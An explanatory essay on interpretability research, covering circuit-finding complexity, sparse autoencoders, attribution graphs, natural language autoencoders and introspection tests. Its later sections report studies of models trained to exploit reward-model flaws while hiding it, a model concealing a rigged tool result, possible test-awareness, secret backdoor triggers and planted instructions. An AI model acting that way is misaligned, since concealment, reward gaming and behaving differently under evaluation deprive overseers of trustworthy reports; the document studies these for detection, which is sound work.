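| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can we produce another input's output by copying over a few of its activations? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
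| Is there a small necessary circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | polynomial | open |
| Which sufficient circuit contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | polynomial | open |

Answering the question about strong responses is a form of readout, and it is easy because we only have to run the inputs and look at the activations. The question about losing neurons is also manageable for a small group, since 20 neurons have only about a million subsets. Counting the sufficient circuits is #P-complete, so a researcher who has found one usually can't work out how many others there are. Méloux and colleagues note that papers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, as though there were only one.

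### A circuit we can find quickly

Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it is sufficient for the behaviour and we know at least one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient. Finding such a circuit takes very few tests.

Suppose we put a network's 16 neurons in any order and remove them in that order. The network gives the right output with none removed and the wrong output with all 16 removed, so at some point removing one more neuron must change the output from right to wrong. To find that point, we first remove 8 neurons, and the output is still right. It is wrong with the first 12 removed, right with the first 10 removed, and wrong with the first 11 removed. The 6 neurons left after removing the first 10 are therefore a sufficient circuit, and this circuit needs the 11th neuron.

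This took four tests, and searching a million neurons would take about 20. But the method doesn't show whether the other five neurons in the circuit contribute anything, and a different starting order could produce an entirely different circuit.

### How many experiments a brain would need

Ramaswamy had already made a similar argument about brains. He imagined a neuroscientist who can silence or stimulate any set of an animal's neurons and see whether the animal still performs a behaviour, such as responding to a smell. The neuroscientist wants to know, for example, which neurons are individually essential, or which is the smallest set that can produce the behaviour alone. Ramaswamy proved that six questions of this kind are NP-hard, even for someone who has the connectome or a perfect simulation of the brain.

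Ramaswamy concluded that fully understanding a neural circuit can require a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. However, the assumption that P ≠ NP rules out only a polynomial number, so growth between polynomial and exponential would still be possible. Even a polynomial number could be too many. Someone who performed one experiment per second on a person for 80 years would complete about 2.5 billion, too few to silence each of the brain's 86 billion neurons once. Ramaswamy found that most of the animals he considered also have more neurons than seconds in their lifespans.

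For a brain of 100 billion neurons, he calculated that about 40 experiments would be enough to find a quasi-minimal circuit. But the neuroscientist would have to silence tens of billions of neurons at a time without killing the animal.

Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved that four of the six questions are PSPACE-hard, which is harder than Ramaswamy had shown. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The difficulty comes from loops in the wiring. A circuit of n neurons that are each on or off has 2ⁿ possible states, and it may go through an enormous number of them before a particular neuron fires. Predicting whether that neuron will ever fire is PSPACE-hard even if no neuron has more than six connections.

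This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because an experimenter doesn't have to predict what the circuit will do. The animal runs the circuit, and many behaviours take only seconds. A single pass through a transformer has no loops, so a computer can always simulate it quickly. However, Ramaswamy's original argument doesn't depend on long simulations. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, also found that the task of understanding a circuit stays hard after many practical obstacles are removed, and that it can't be approximated.

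### Why trained networks may be easier

These proofs concern the worst case. Ordinary training might never produce a network like the one that encodes a clique problem. Trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier, just as the regular structure of adders makes them easier to verify. Nobody has proved that circuits are hard to find in a typical trained network. Encryption, by contrast, depends on problems that are hard in typical cases too.

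NP-complete problems are also often solvable in practice. Programmers can express the search for a circuit that works on one input as a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Existing programs solve many large problems of this kind.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could be easier to search, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Different search methods often give conflicting results, and some of the circuits they find don't reproduce the behaviour reliably. Redundancy might make the search easier, because a network with many circuits sufficient for the behaviour gives a search more chances to find one. But those circuits may also be competing explanations, in which case finding one shows less about how the network produces the behaviour.

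Researchers can also accept an approximate match. Most of the proofs are about circuits whose output matches the network's exactly, but a researcher studying a language model is usually content if the circuit's probabilities for the next word are close to the network's. Adolfi and colleagues list this relaxation as a subject for future work.

### How researchers search in practice

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, the connection-removing method that later did well on InterpBench's artificial networks. One of their tests used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. ACDC also runs the model on an altered sentence, in which the war begins in 1701, and saves the activations. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each connection's value in turn with the saved one. If a replacement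 changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves that connection out of the circuit.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had identified all 68 by hand. But the result of such a search depends on the threshold and the order of removal. If two connections carry the same information and either is enough, ACDC removes the first because the second still works. It then keeps the second because nothing else can replace it, so the resulting circuit does not show that there was a backup.

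Testing tens of thousands of connections separately is slow, so later methods estimate all their effects at once. If a is a connection's normal activation, a′ is its activation on the altered sentence, and L measures the error in the output, then

effect of replacing a with a′ ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a.

The last term is the slope of L, which is how fast the error changes as a changes. A computer can calculate the slopes for all the connections at once, in about the time it takes to run the model a few times. The estimate is poor when the error hardly responds to a small change in a but jumps after a larger one, so some methods average the slope at several points between a and a′.

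Another approach assigns each connection a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). Training adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the behaviour while reducing as many as possible to 0. In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues released MIB, a benchmark for comparing such methods, and found that the methods using slope-based estimates or these trained numbers located circuits best.

All of these methods run in a reasonable time, so none is likely to solve the problems that Adolfi and colleagues proved hard. ACDC often finds something useful anyway, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest this is because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

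### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed search methods that prove certain facts about the circuits they find. One guarantee covers a continuous range of inputs instead of a list of examples. For a chosen image x, it states that

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within a distance ε of x.

To prove this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed the same image to both. They use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's possible outputs, to check that their outputs can never differ by more than δ. The verifier uses approximations to save time, so it may fail to prove a statement that is true.

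Researchers usually fix the parts of the network outside the circuit at zero, at their average activation, or at values from a few other inputs, and a circuit may work only for the values they chose. As a second guarantee, Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's for all the values those parts would take over a range of inputs.

They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their toy example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. Part 1 carries x₂, parts 2 and 3 each carry x₁, parts 4 and 5 each carry x₁ XOR x₂, and part 6 is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six parts, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂.

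| Kind of circuit | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular part breaks it | parts 1 to 6 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | parts 1 to 5 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | part 1 |

A search that removes one part at a time can remove part 6, but removing any other part on its own changes the output. The search therefore stops with five parts, although part 1 alone would be enough. To find this smaller circuit, it would have to remove several parts at once.

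This can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a condition Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Suppose a circuit still works after we remove a group of parts. It would also work if we put back all but one of them, so we could have removed that one part by itself. Under monotonicity, then, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. The toy network fails the condition because part 1 works alone but parts 1 and 2 together don't.

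Stronger guarantees require more checks. In a network with 32,000 connections, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 15 checks, and one pass of removals takes 32,000. Repeating the passes until no single connection can be removed may take up to about a billion checks. Each check may require a slow proof.

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on image-recognition networks that researchers commonly use to evaluate verifiers. They reported that tiny changes to an image could break circuits found by sampling, while their own circuits came with proofs. They did not test language models, and the input guarantee covers only images close to the ones they chose. The proofs also do not show what the circuit's parts represent.

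### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers can try to train a network whose circuits are easier to find, instead of searching an ordinary one. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

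Gao's team then looked for the circuits behind simple tasks by training dials as described above. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in the circuit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes the two types. An attention head later in the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. This comes close to algorithm recovery for one small behaviour. The circuit still did the task when the team fixed everything outside it at average values, and the model failed when they disabled the circuit.

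On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

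A network with few connections can still be hard to search. The network that encodes a clique problem also has mostly zero weights, and Sharma and Srivastava's result holds for neurons with six connections. The evidence that sparse models are easier to read therefore comes from the circuits that Gao's team found in them, for simple tasks the team chose by hand. The team also tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training translations between their activations, so that a circuit in the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. They described those results as preliminary.

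## Reading the internal states of large language models

Sparse models like those of Gao's team need far more computation than ordinary ones, so researchers studying a leading language model usually have to work with its densely packed activations. Some split each activation into simpler parts and trace how the parts affect one another. Others train a second language model to describe the activation in English. Both approaches produce descriptions in words, which are easy to read, but an incorrect description can look as plausible as a correct one.

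### More concepts than neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces an activation of thousands of numbers for each token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that individual neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

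Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 |
| tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron stands for a single concept. We measure how strongly an activation points towards "cats" by multiplying each of its two numbers by the matching number in the "cats" row and adding the results. If the text is only about cats, the activation is (1, 0), which scores 1 for cats and −0.5 for tax and rain. Ignoring negative scores leaves only cats, which is correct. If the text is about cats and tax, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5 for both and −1 for rain. If it is about all three, the numbers cancel to (0, 0), and we can no longer tell which concepts were present. Superposition therefore works well only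 when few concepts are active at once.

A large layer can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, with little interference between them. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, for example, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 in magnitude.

An observer who wants to separate the concepts doesn't know their directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for them. It approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with many more directions available than there are numbers in h. Training makes this total as small as possible:

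‖h − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ)‖² + λ × (a penalty for using many directions).

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The penalty forces the autoencoder to approximate each activation with only a few directions, which researchers call features. They name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

Training rewards the autoencoder for accurate approximations, not for features that people can understand. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that a label may predict when a feature is active but describe only something that tends to accompany it. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Their survey lists several recurring problems: some features are never active, some duplicate others,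 and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. This variation complicates the search for the variables that the model itself uses, because those don't depend on how the autoencoder started.

### From Dallas to Austin

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the model calculated it. To trace the calculation, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's neurons with features. Each feature takes the activation at one layer as input and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones. Training makes these contributions add up to roughly the original neurons' output, and again penalizes using many features.

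Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, using 30 million features. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, whose arrows show how features influence one another. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

aₛ × w(s → t),

where aₛ is how active s is and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection. A feature's input is the sum of the arrows leading into it, and it becomes active if that sum is high enough. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential ones. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

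In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that it did this partly by working out the state first and partly through a more direct, memorised link between Dallas and Austin. To work out the state, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then combined with features for saying a capital city to promote "Austin".

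The researchers tested this account by changing features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| suppress "say a capital" | the model's answer is no longer a capital |
| replace "Texas" with "California" | the model answers "Sacramento" |

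The researchers found the California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The last result is the most informative, because if the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing Texas to California would not be expected to produce Sacramento. The experiment resembles the swaps used in causal abstraction, and it is evidence that the answer depends causally on an intermediate variable, the state, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before they saw the effects of the changes, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results.

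### What the replacement model leaves out

An attribution graph describes the replacement model and may not be true of the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared a small 18-layer language model with its replacement, using prompts that the original continued correctly but without great confidence. The replacement chose the same next token for 50% of them.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model at each layer by adding the difference between the original's output and its own. The final output then matches the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections, which appear in the graph as "error nodes". An exact match doesn't prove that the two models work in the same way. The corrections are right only for that prompt, so the models may respond differently if someone changes a feature.

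The graph also doesn't explain the model's attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues copy these patterns from the original model, so the graph shows which information moved from one word to another but not why. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", for example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affected the attention patterns.

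Even the interventions are partly circular. The researchers hold the layers before a chosen point at the values that follow from their change, so any effects in those layers automatically agree with the graph's direct predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. Claude itself produced "Sacramento", although the features the researchers changed came from the replacement model.

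The method gave researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and each captures only a small part of what the model was doing. They come closer to recovering an algorithm than anything researchers have achieved with human brains, but only for fragments of selected behaviours.

### Turning activations into text and back

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method in May 2026 that produces English directly. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor:

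1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation h at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. They insert h into the verbaliser's prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

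The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Here h̄ is the average activation. As with the R² score for the worm simulations, always guessing the average gives a score of 0 and a perfect match gives 1.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise many texts. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and trained the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Training the two models together raised it to 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, a publicly available model, this joint training took a day and a half on 16 powerful processors.

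The score does not require the description to be true, or even readable, so a verbaliser could learn a code that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Starting from summaries helps prevent this, as does a penalty for drifting too far from their style. The researchers also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points, and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

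### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same couplet to a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the verbaliser's description of the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

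They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers calculated the difference between them, Δ. They then changed the activation in the original model from h to

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α controls the strength of the change. At sufficient strength the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one that compared the man's hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

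Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the change might just have made the model more likely to write that word. In an experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They edited the description of an activation in the formula, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" for even numbers. Adding the resulting difference increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random direction did. The edit didn't name the answer it produced, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour was fragile and seemed not to occur in the publicly available version of the model.

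The descriptions can also lead to discoveries outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The prompt included the word "vodka", but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They found the same pattern in transcripts where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

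The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The result is convincing because the hypothesis could easily have been wrong, and they could check it without relying on the verbaliser.

### Invented details

Verbalisers also make false claims about the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this happens at a "substantial" rate, which stays roughly flat during training. They had another language model extract the claims and compare them with the text. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

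Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description increased reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

These checks cover only claims about the text the model was reading. Claims about how the model was processing the text are harder to check, but another method can sometimes test them. In one case, the model had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 beforehand and relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this explanation, because features for "ends in 91" were active before the model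 used the tool and influenced the final answer more than features for "ends in 92" did.

### Tests with a known answer

Some researchers build tests in which they know what the activation should contain. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret, and inserts one of 58 chosen concepts into a model's activations. In another test, the model needs a broken tool to finish an office task. If it fakes a result without disclosing it, a second model checks whether the verbaliser's text contains phrases suggesting that the result is fake. Results on this test varied widely when the researchers repeated training with a different random start, so they didn't use the test to compare versions of the method.

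Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model with a planted goal. Other researchers had trained it on documents describing a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. A second language model, acting as an auditor, had to find the underlying cause of this behaviour.

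Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, something the researchers had not reliably observed with earlier tools. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the model it was examining, so its own weights contained some knowledge of the fictitious study. Some of what it reported about the study might have come from those weights rather than from the activation. The choice of layer also mattered. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's particular preferences but not the idea of flaws in reward models.

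Another kind of decoder, called an activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on examples with known answers. An oracle can be easier to use than a verbaliser, but the question gives the oracle a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simple changes in the wording of a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked about a response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

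The most thorough test against known answers comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. Their system reads the activations of a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, as it produces the last 128 tokens of a response, and lists the instructions the model was given. The researchers had the original prompts, so they could compare PRISM's list with the actual instructions. They used two measures:

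coverage = actual instructions recovered / all actual instructions

hallucination rate = unsupported items on the list / all items on the list.

If a prompt contains six instructions and PRISM lists five items, four right and one unsupported, its coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, and its hallucination rate is 1/5, or 0.2. The researchers calibrated a language model against human judgements, then used it to judge the matches.

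Across 1,000 prompts, PRISM had an average coverage of 0.767 and a hallucination rate of 0.020. The researchers also gave the response, but not the activations, to another language model, GPT-5.5. This is an important comparison, because someone can often guess the instructions by reading the response. They also ran PRISM on activations recorded while the response was cut off from the prompt, so that its tokens couldn't draw on the prompt directly. The table gives the coverage for each type of prompt:

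| Prompt | PRISM | GPT-5.5, response only | PRISM, prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary requests | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.930 |
| roles and formatting rules | 0.761 | 0.444 | 0.481 |
| hidden objectives | 0.646 | 0.461 | 0.328 |
| instructions planted in a document | 0.685 | 0.536 | 0.412 |
| average | 0.767 | 0.590 | 0.538 |

The activations added little to what a reader could infer from the response to an ordinary request, but much more when the response didn't reveal the instructions. GPT-5.5 also did better on average than an activation oracle trained for the same model (coverage 0.536), so a decoder that reads activations isn't necessarily better than one that reads text.

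With the prompt blocked, PRISM lost its average advantage over GPT-5.5. This suggests that much of the advantage came from information about the prompt in the response's activations. Gressel and colleagues are more cautious, because PRISM had never processed activations recorded under these conditions and might have done badly for that reason alone.

PRISM recovers the instructions that a model received, whether or not it followed them. In a separate test, Qwen complied with none of 1,500 harmful prompts, but PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. This is strong evidence that instructions can be read from a model's internal states, but it doesn't show which instructions affected the response. Gressel and colleagues name that as the next thing to study.

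### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score tests the wrong thing, because a description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it while being wrong about what the activation does.

Suppose a verbaliser writes that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the second claim would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the second claim is true.

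Other results also suggest that a description can identify an activation without describing it well. Chalnev independently developed a similar method whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). But simple linear probes did better at classifying the same activations.

A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) found a similar gap between two sparse autoencoders. One described each token separately, and the other described the average activation over a whole turn in a conversation. When a model answered a number puzzle incorrectly, the strongest features for individual tokens were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest feature for the average was about wrong answers to number puzzles. The token features identified a turn from among ten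 with 95% accuracy, compared with 74% for the averaged features. But a language model used as a judge chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time.

The rhyme and reward experiments are the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. When the researchers changed the description, the model's behaviour changed as expected from the new description. Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the description was tested by the intervention, not by the reconstruction score. A false description would have scored just as high if it had led the reconstructor to the same activation.

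This seems right, but the reconstructor also makes such interventions easier, so the method is still useful. Šekrst and Geld suggest routinely using the reconstructor this way. A researcher would edit a claim about what an activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for the claim. If it does, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

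Other researchers are moving away from judging a description by its overall score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) assesses each claim in a description separately. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks a fixed list of phrases by how well they fit an activation, then swaps in a different activation to check that the ranking changes.

Checks like these are hardest to apply to the hidden states that safety researchers most want to find. One example is a model's representation of its situation as a test, which could lead it to behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's descriptions referred to testing in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 standard evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own responses. By comparison, the descriptions referred to testing in 2 of 50 transcripts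 of real programming work, both of which were about designing evaluations.

The references became more common when the researchers steered the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and less common when they steered away from it. More realistic prompts also tended to make the references less common. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only recorded an artificial-sounding prompt, or the format of a well-known benchmark, would follow the same pattern. The results show that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

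### What would show that a model has a belief

A belief is more than the presence of a concept. We can't tell from active features for "Texas" whether the model represents that Dallas is in Texas, that it isn't, or only that the text is about Texas. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argued that researchers should try to decode attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. The ambitious version, which he called "thought logging", would record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. The methods described so far mostly recover concepts and topics. A verbaliser writes whole propositions, but it supplies the grammar itself, and the activation may not contain anything that corresponds to that grammar.

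The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model represents its beliefs. It should be accurate on subjects the model knows well, and coherent, so that strong confidence in a statement goes with weak confidence in its negation. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers. In earlier work, they had found that probes that supposedly detected whether a model took a statement to be true failed on simple negations.

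The Dallas experiment supports the claim that the model uses its representation of Texas, but only for one question. If the change from Texas to California had altered a belief about where Dallas is, it should also affect the model's answers about the state's governor, largest city and neighbours, and make the model less likely to agree that Dallas is in Texas. If it affected only the model's answer about the capital, it would look more like interference with one calculation.

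The reward experiment has a similar gap. Šekrst and Geld note that the edited activation might represent a belief about the reward, an instruction or just a tendency to give a certain kind of answer. A belief's effect on behaviour depends on the model's goal, which suggests a way to tell these apart. Researchers could make the same edit, so that even numbers seem to be penalised, but also tell the model to get the lowest possible score. The model should then prefer even numbers if the edit changed a belief about the reward, but still prefer odd numbers if it only made odd answers more likely.

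Researchers could check whether the model believes it is being tested in a similar way, by varying a prompt's style separately from the evidence about its source. They could give the model an awkwardly written request with strong evidence that it came from a real user, and a natural-sounding request with strong evidence that it was part of an evaluation. If the verbaliser's output mentioned testing only for the awkward request, the activation would probably reflect the prompt's style.

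If a model has beliefs, it might represent some of them in a form that a verbaliser can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility and give the example of a model trained to misbehave when a secret trigger appears. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, although other methods can detect it. So if a belief doesn't appear in the decoded text, that is not good evidence that the model lacks it.

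### Why fluent text is weak evidence of consciousness

According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic announced natural language autoencoders as a way of "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and news reports described them as revealing what AI models really think. Šekrst and Geld worry that people will take the descriptions as evidence that the model is conscious.

A verbaliser would probably write about thoughts whether or not the model it describes had any, because it is itself a language model trained on human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts and feelings. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the verbaliser's training summaries in response to a prompt that asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. The penalty for drifting from their style then helped to preserve this way of writing. We therefore can't assume that the wording came from the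 recording, as is also true of the language models that turn weak brain signals into fluent sentences.

The reconstruction score can't show which wording is more accurate, because a description in terms of thoughts and one in neutral terms could identify the same activation equally well. Researchers could test how much the wording matters by training a second verbaliser on summaries that never mention thinking, feeling or noticing. If it reached the same score without using such words, their presence in the first verbaliser's descriptions would be weak evidence about the model.

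Asking the model about itself doesn't avoid the problem. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments that seemed to show that language models can monitor their own internal states. In one type of experiment, a model saw examples of text with labels derived from its own activations, then predicted the labels for new examples. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, so that they no longer matched anything in the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label.

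In other experiments, researchers added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether anyone had tampered with its activations. Anthropic's models could sometimes tell. But in the original design, the model's internal state was unusual in every trial with tampering. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. The four models they tested often reported tampering in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models seemed to detect something unusual without identifying its source.

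These results don't show that language models lack introspection, and Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Anthropic models that the original study used. They argue that better evidence would require finding a separate process inside the model that represents its other states. Finding one would still not settle whether the model is conscious, because theories of consciousness disagree about whether a system must represent its own states to be conscious and whether doing so is enough.

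## A computation, and perhaps a mind, run under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. An observer without the key could record every voltage in the machine and still have no practical way to find out what it was computing. Better measuring tools shouldn't help, though they may eventually help researchers find out what a language model believes. Computer scientists and philosophers have therefore asked whether a mind could exist that nobody could detect.

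### Calculating with encrypted bits

A toy version of the method works on single bits. The key is a secret odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit m, the owner picks two random whole numbers, a small one r and a larger one q, and calculates

c = m + 2r + 101q.

With r = 3 and q = 7, the bit 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714. With r = 2 and q = 5, the bit 0 becomes 0 + 4 + 505 = 509. To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. The remainder for 714 is 7, which is odd, so the bit is 1. The remainder for 509 is 4, which is even, so the bit is 0.

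Suppose the owner sends 714 and 509 to someone else's computer and keeps the key at home. That computer can still calculate with the two numbers:

| Calculation | Result | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 714 + 509 | 1,223 | 11 | 1 |
| 714 × 509 | 363,426 | 28 | 0 |
| 1,223 + 363,426 | 364,649 | 39 | 1 |

The sum decrypts to 1 because exactly one of the original bits is 1, so addition works as XOR. The product decrypts to 0 because the bits aren't both 1, so multiplication works as AND. Adding these two results gives OR, and adding 1 to an encrypted bit flips it. With these operations, the computer can evaluate any logic circuit, and therefore any program that runs for a limited number of steps.

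The random number r, called noise, protects the key. Without it, every encrypted 0 would be an exact multiple of the key, such as 505 or 707, and anyone could recover the key, 101, by calculating the greatest common divisor of those two numbers. The greatest common divisor of 714 and 509 is 1, which doesn't reveal the key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues, 2009) presents a scheme of this kind, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden number from a list of its near-multiples. Real keys are enormous, but an attacker could try every key of the size used in this example.

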